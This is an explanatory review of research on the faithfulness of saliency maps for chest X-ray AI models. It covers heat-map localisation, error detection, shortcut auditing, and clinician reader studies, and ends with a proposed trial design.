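An enlarged heart covers a large area in nearly the same place on every film, so a saliency map could highlight it without using anything specific to the patient. In 2021, Arun and colleagues' average mask matched or beat most saliency methods. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad have since made a similar comparison for vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words.

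According to The New Indian Express, a study accepted by the MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging used thousands of public chest X-rays to compare heat maps from four models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had identified. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped the radiologists' regions best. A Russian news article, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), reports that on typical cases the models' attention located disease no more accurately than simple anatomical templates built from averaged data. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma marked places that depended on the individual X-ray only in atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average.

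The result on typical cases is less damning than it seems. Suppose that in 90 of 100 films, fluid has collected at the base of the right lung. A template that always marks this spot is right 90 times. A model that examines every film carefully can do better only on the other ten, and an average over all 100 would barely show the difference. Results on the atypical films should therefore be reported separately, and a radiologist is also most likely to need help with these films. Language models that point to findings directly can show the same pattern. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, GPT-4 did well on diseases with a fixed location but poorly on those that can appear anywhere.

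The principal investigator of the Hyderabad study, Syed Faizan, told the newspaper that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. When the team removed the diagnostic information, localisation got worse. If he is right, the map is partly a result of the diagnosis, so it doesn't give a doctor independent evidence for that diagnosis.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found even weaker localisation. On 637 cases from the Spanish PadChest collection, MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention inside the box around the disease, less than in a box shifted away from the disease (4.2%) or in randomly placed boxes (about 5%). On X-rays with pixel-level outlines, no method for explaining a vision-language model put more than 22% of its attributions inside the outline. But two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays scored significantly better against the true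 outlines than against shuffled ones on every measure, so the X-rays or the scoring method alone can't explain the poor results.

Some of these models hardly use the image. *Attention Without Grounding* cites companion work in which LLaVA-RAD's answers matched its text-only answers 99.1% of the time. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) also identified systems that ignore the image, and these scored zero for grounding on every finding. A faithful map for such a system would be blank, but most software would rescale it and still show a bright red spot somewhere.

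### Whether a plausible map means a correct finding

Radiologists might use a saliency map to spot a network's errors rather than to locate disease. If the map highlights an area outside the chest, something has probably gone wrong, and if it highlights the lungs, the finding seems more credible. Chapagai and colleagues tested how reliable this reasoning is when software applies it to a network moved to a new hospital.

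The films came from the NIH, Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert collection) and Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for every combination of film and finding. A network flagged a finding when its score for that finding exceeded a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

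To measure plausibility without a human reader, Chapagai and colleagues calculated what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If the chest fills 60% of the film and contains 93% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.55. Attribution spread evenly over the whole film gives an $E$ of 1. The table shows the probability that a correct flag from the DenseNet had a higher value than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. The confidence margin is how far the network's score lay above its threshold.

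| Score used to detect errors | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment, Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, LIME | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

The LIME results come from smaller samples because LIME is slow to run. SHAP gave 0.454 at the NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi. For the transformer, none of the three methods did much better than chance at any hospital.

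The network's confidence was therefore the better warning, though a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. Combining the two signals didn't help. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a combined error detector, with and without enrichment, on NIH films and tested it at the other hospitals. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's detector was worse with enrichment, by 0.023 on the scale of the table. For both networks and all three hospitals, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

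They attribute the loss in Hanoi to a reversal. At the NIH, once the detector took confidence into account, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so it learned to treat concentration as evidence that a flag was wrong. In Hanoi, concentration was evidence that a flag was right. "Reversal" is a strong word, because the NIH result for enrichment alone, 0.484, has a confidence interval that includes 0.5. The relation was close to zero at the NIH and weakly positive in Hanoi. Much of the change also came from the mix of diseases, since enrichment within single findings was near chance at both hospitals. The practical warning still holds, because a hospital can't know in advance which mix of errors it will get.

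Arithmetic explains part of the failure. In a DenseNet, the unclipped Grad-CAM map $M$ for a finding is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, and its cells satisfy

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(S - b)$$

where $S$ is the logit, $b$ a constant and $HW$ the number of cells. The map takes the evidence already contained in the score and spreads it over the film. It adds information about where the evidence lies, but a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest as well. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1.

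Enrichment treats the whole chest as one region, so a map that marks the correct lung can get the same value as one that marks the wrong lung, a difference a radiologist would notice. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this summary of a map and ran no reader study. Their result counts against automatic alarms that check whether the red patch lies in the chest, and against feeling reassured when it does. It doesn't show what a radiologist could learn from the patch's exact position.

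Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. When the output layer was randomised, the new maps' average rank correlation with the originals was 0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but were almost useless as a warning of errors.

In the study's largest failure, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked films with oedema above most of the others, but the old threshold no longer suited the new films. More faithful or otherwise better maps would not have prevented this. A hospital with a few hundred labelled films of its own would gain more by resetting the thresholds than by checking maps.

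### Finding a shortcut nobody knows about

Auditing looks like a better use for imperfect maps, and it has had a well-known success. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks like those many teams built early in the pandemic. In one training set, the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a public online repository and the others came from the NIH, so a network could separate the two groups by recognising the source of each X-ray. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

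The saliency maps showed some attribution in the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and areas near the edge of the film. DeGrave and colleagues then altered the suspected regions, for example by exchanging the markers between films, and checked how the networks' scores changed. They also trained generative networks to turn negative films into positive ones and examined what had to change. These experiments confirmed the shortcuts that the maps had suggested.

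*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a single attention head, one of the units that control how a transformer mixes information between image patches. On a film with the letters "D CLINO" in the top left corner, this head placed 34.6% of its attention on the patch with the letters, 68 times what uniform attention would give it. It favoured corners in this way on 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Those films stood out for high local contrast in the corner, not for brightness. Strong attention to the letters raises the suspicion of a shortcut but does not prove that the diagnosis depends on them. Blanking the corner and rerunning the network is an easy way to check.

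Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) were less encouraging in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artificial shortcuts in several datasets, including hand radiographs, so that a network could predict one class from a hospital tag, a stripe or a slight blur of the background. They trained other networks without the shortcut. This made it possible to compare maps in situations that an ordinary audit confuses:

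| Network | Film | A useful map would |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | With the tag | Mark the tag |
| Relies on the tag | Without the tag | Differ from a normal network's map |
| Doesn't rely on the tag | With the tag | Leave the tag unmarked |

The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut and happens to examine films without the tag. Her maps can't highlight the tag, so the network looks normal unless they differ in some other way. The third row tests for false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found the explanations ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut in advance, especially for the blur. They also found that attribution methods sometimes indicated reliance on a shortcut that the network didn't use.

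Sun, Koch and Baumgartner reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (MICCAI 2023). They added three types of artificial confounder to chest radiographs and tested five post-hoc methods, along with Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and Sun and colleagues conclude that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour. However, SHAP came last for fidelity in the 2025 meta-analysis.

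These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the person looking at the maps knew different things in each. Sun and colleagues planted the confounders themselves, so they could measure whether the attributions responded to them. DeGrave and colleagues didn't know the shortcuts in advance, but they had good reason to look for some because the films came from different sources and accuracy had fallen at other hospitals. Adebayo and colleagues consider an engineer who has no such reason and must notice a problem from the maps alone.

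Whether a map can expose a shortcut also depends on the type of shortcut. A map can mark a tag because it occupies only a few patches, but a blur affects the whole background, so no single patch is more responsible than the others. LIME has the same difficulty with Ribeiro and colleagues' sepia photographs. An engineer who suspects a blur would do better to sharpen half of the films and compare the scores.

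False alarms do little harm in an audit if the auditor can test them. Suppose she has a list of 20 possible shortcuts, of which the network uses two. If the maps mark both of those and nine others, she finds both with 11 experiments instead of 20. If the maps mark only one of the two, she may stop looking after finding it. For auditing, researchers would therefore do better to report how often a method misses a shortcut than how closely its maps resemble an outline.

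Even people who notice a misplaced patch on a heat map may misinterpret it. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heat maps from a network that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. They accepted 54.3% and gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the heat lay on pacemaker leads and other hardware instead of the disease. The study counts these as localisation failures, but patients with tubes and wires are often sicker than others, so the network may well have used the hardware to predict urgency. If so, some of the worst-graded maps may have been the most informative, because they exposed that shortcut. In a separate check on 100 films, the network's urgency levels agreed with a radiologist's only slightly better than chance (weighted kappa 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). Erasing the wires from the films would show whether they contributed to this poor agreement.

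### Clinicians and a biased model

The best-known randomised experiment is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). In it, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case gave symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

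Every clinician first assessed two cases without help, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with a model's predictions. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see image explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. In three of the six cases, the model was deliberately biased. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

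| Help provided | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't prove that explanations were useless. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model, so the explanations can't have been an adequate safeguard here.

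Age bias is a hard test for a saliency map because an overlay can mark bones or soft tissue but cannot show that the model used the patient's age. A clinician would have to infer that from a highlight in an unexpected place. Most of the participants were also not radiologists. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on overlays to protect general hospital staff from hidden biases, but weaker evidence about a radiologist checking a marked nodule.

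That difference may explain why maps did help the radiologists looking for lung lesions in the study by Senoner and colleagues. If a map marks a spot and the radiologist sees nothing there, she has a reason to disagree. She doesn't need to know how the network reached its prediction, and a detector that draws boxes might help her just as much.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024, *Radiology*) compared local and global explanations of AI advice. In the study, 220 physicians from radiology, internal medicine and emergency medicine read chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Local explanations highlighted part of the patient's radiograph, while global explanations showed example images from earlier cases to illustrate how the assistant reached a diagnosis.

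When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also saved time, and physicians were quicker to accept advice that came with them, whether or not it was correct. Prinster and colleagues call this quick acceptance "simple trust" and note that it can help or harm.

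How much it helps depends on how often the assistant is right. If $a$ is the share of correct advice, the overall accuracy is

$$0.928a + 0.236(1-a) \quad\text{(local)}, \qquad 0.853a + 0.261(1-a) \quad\text{(global)}.$$

For an assistant that is right nine times in ten, this gives 85.9% and 79.4%. Local explanations do better unless the assistant is wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. This is a good argument for using highlights to present good advice. But the same physicians followed bad advice about three times out of four, and highlighting did nothing to prevent it. The assistant was also simulated, so the highlights had no trained network to be faithful to, and evidently a highlight can persuade a physician without explaining anything.

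### What readers like

Many studies ask experts for their opinion of the maps instead of measuring their decisions. In the Hyderabad study, two radiologists preferred MedGemma's maps, although MAIRA-2's had overlapped the disease better. The researchers suggest that a broader patch can be more useful because radiologists often need to examine the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent. This is a fair criticism of scoring maps only by overlap, but with two readers and 124 cases, it remains a hypothesis. The radiologists' ratings also don't show whether either map would have changed a diagnosis.

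*Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* surveyed studies with medical practitioners and found that few of the studies tested their results for statistical significance, which led to overly optimistic conclusions. Reports often left out important details, such as what the participants saw on the screen, where the study took place and whether they were paid. A preference for one saliency map over another is hard to interpret without knowing whether the participants also saw the patient's history or the network's score.

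### A trial that would test fidelity itself

None of these experiments varied fidelity while keeping everything else the same. Jabbour and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations, and Prinster and colleagues compared two formats. A map has to be faithful to help by describing the network, but an unfaithful map could still help by pointing to a likely place or by making the reader look at the film for longer.

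A reader study could separate them. Researchers would start with a network whose behaviour they had measured, including at least one shortcut. A network that detects pneumothorax partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it would be a good choice, because its mistakes matter. It would be most likely to miss the patients whom nobody has treated yet. The researchers would then assign radiologists at random to one of these groups:

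1. The film and the network's score.
2. The same, with a map that has done well in fidelity tests on this network.
3. The same, with a decoy of similar size, smoothness and colour, placed where the disease usually appears.

Each radiologist should stay in one group, since a reader who saw both faithful maps and decoys might stop trusting either. The films would need to include many cases that the network got wrong, and the researchers would report those separately. They would also have to show maps for findings that the network did not flag, to test whether a map helps when the network misses a pneumothorax.

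If the second group caught more of the network's errors than the third, the maps' fidelity would explain the difference. If both groups did equally well and better than the first, the benefit would come from having a plausible spot to check, and a hospital could use a template or a lesion detector instead. The decoys would also test Ghassemi's concern that doctors read their own opinion into a map. If she is right, radiologists should find the decoys as convincing as the faithful maps.

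Detecting small effects would require many readers. In the *JAMA* experiment, which had 457 clinicians, the interval extended about five points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to two points would take roughly six times as many clinicians, or about 2,800, if each read the same number of cases. Fewer would be needed if each read more cases, which is easier to arrange with archived films than with long written cases.

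Studies of archived films can show whether maps improve doctors' decisions, but not whether they improve patients' health. No hospital should give decoy maps to doctors who are treating patients, but it could randomise between showing a map and showing none, or between two methods that are already in use and differ clearly in fidelity on its network. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would suit a network whose last feature maps go straight into a single fully connected layer without being averaged first, because HiResCAM is exact there and Grad-CAM isn't. They wouldn't suit a DenseNet-121, which averages its feature maps, because both methods would produce the same map. The trial would measure delayed treatment, missed disease and unnecessary scans.

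If doctors miss a serious finding in 5% of the patients who have one when using one kind of map, and in 4% when using the other, a trial needs about 6,700 such patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it needs more, because results from patients with the same radiologist aren't independent. Finding that many patients would probably take several hospitals. The trial should include at least one hospital whose films were not used to develop the network, because the network's errors are most likely to change there.
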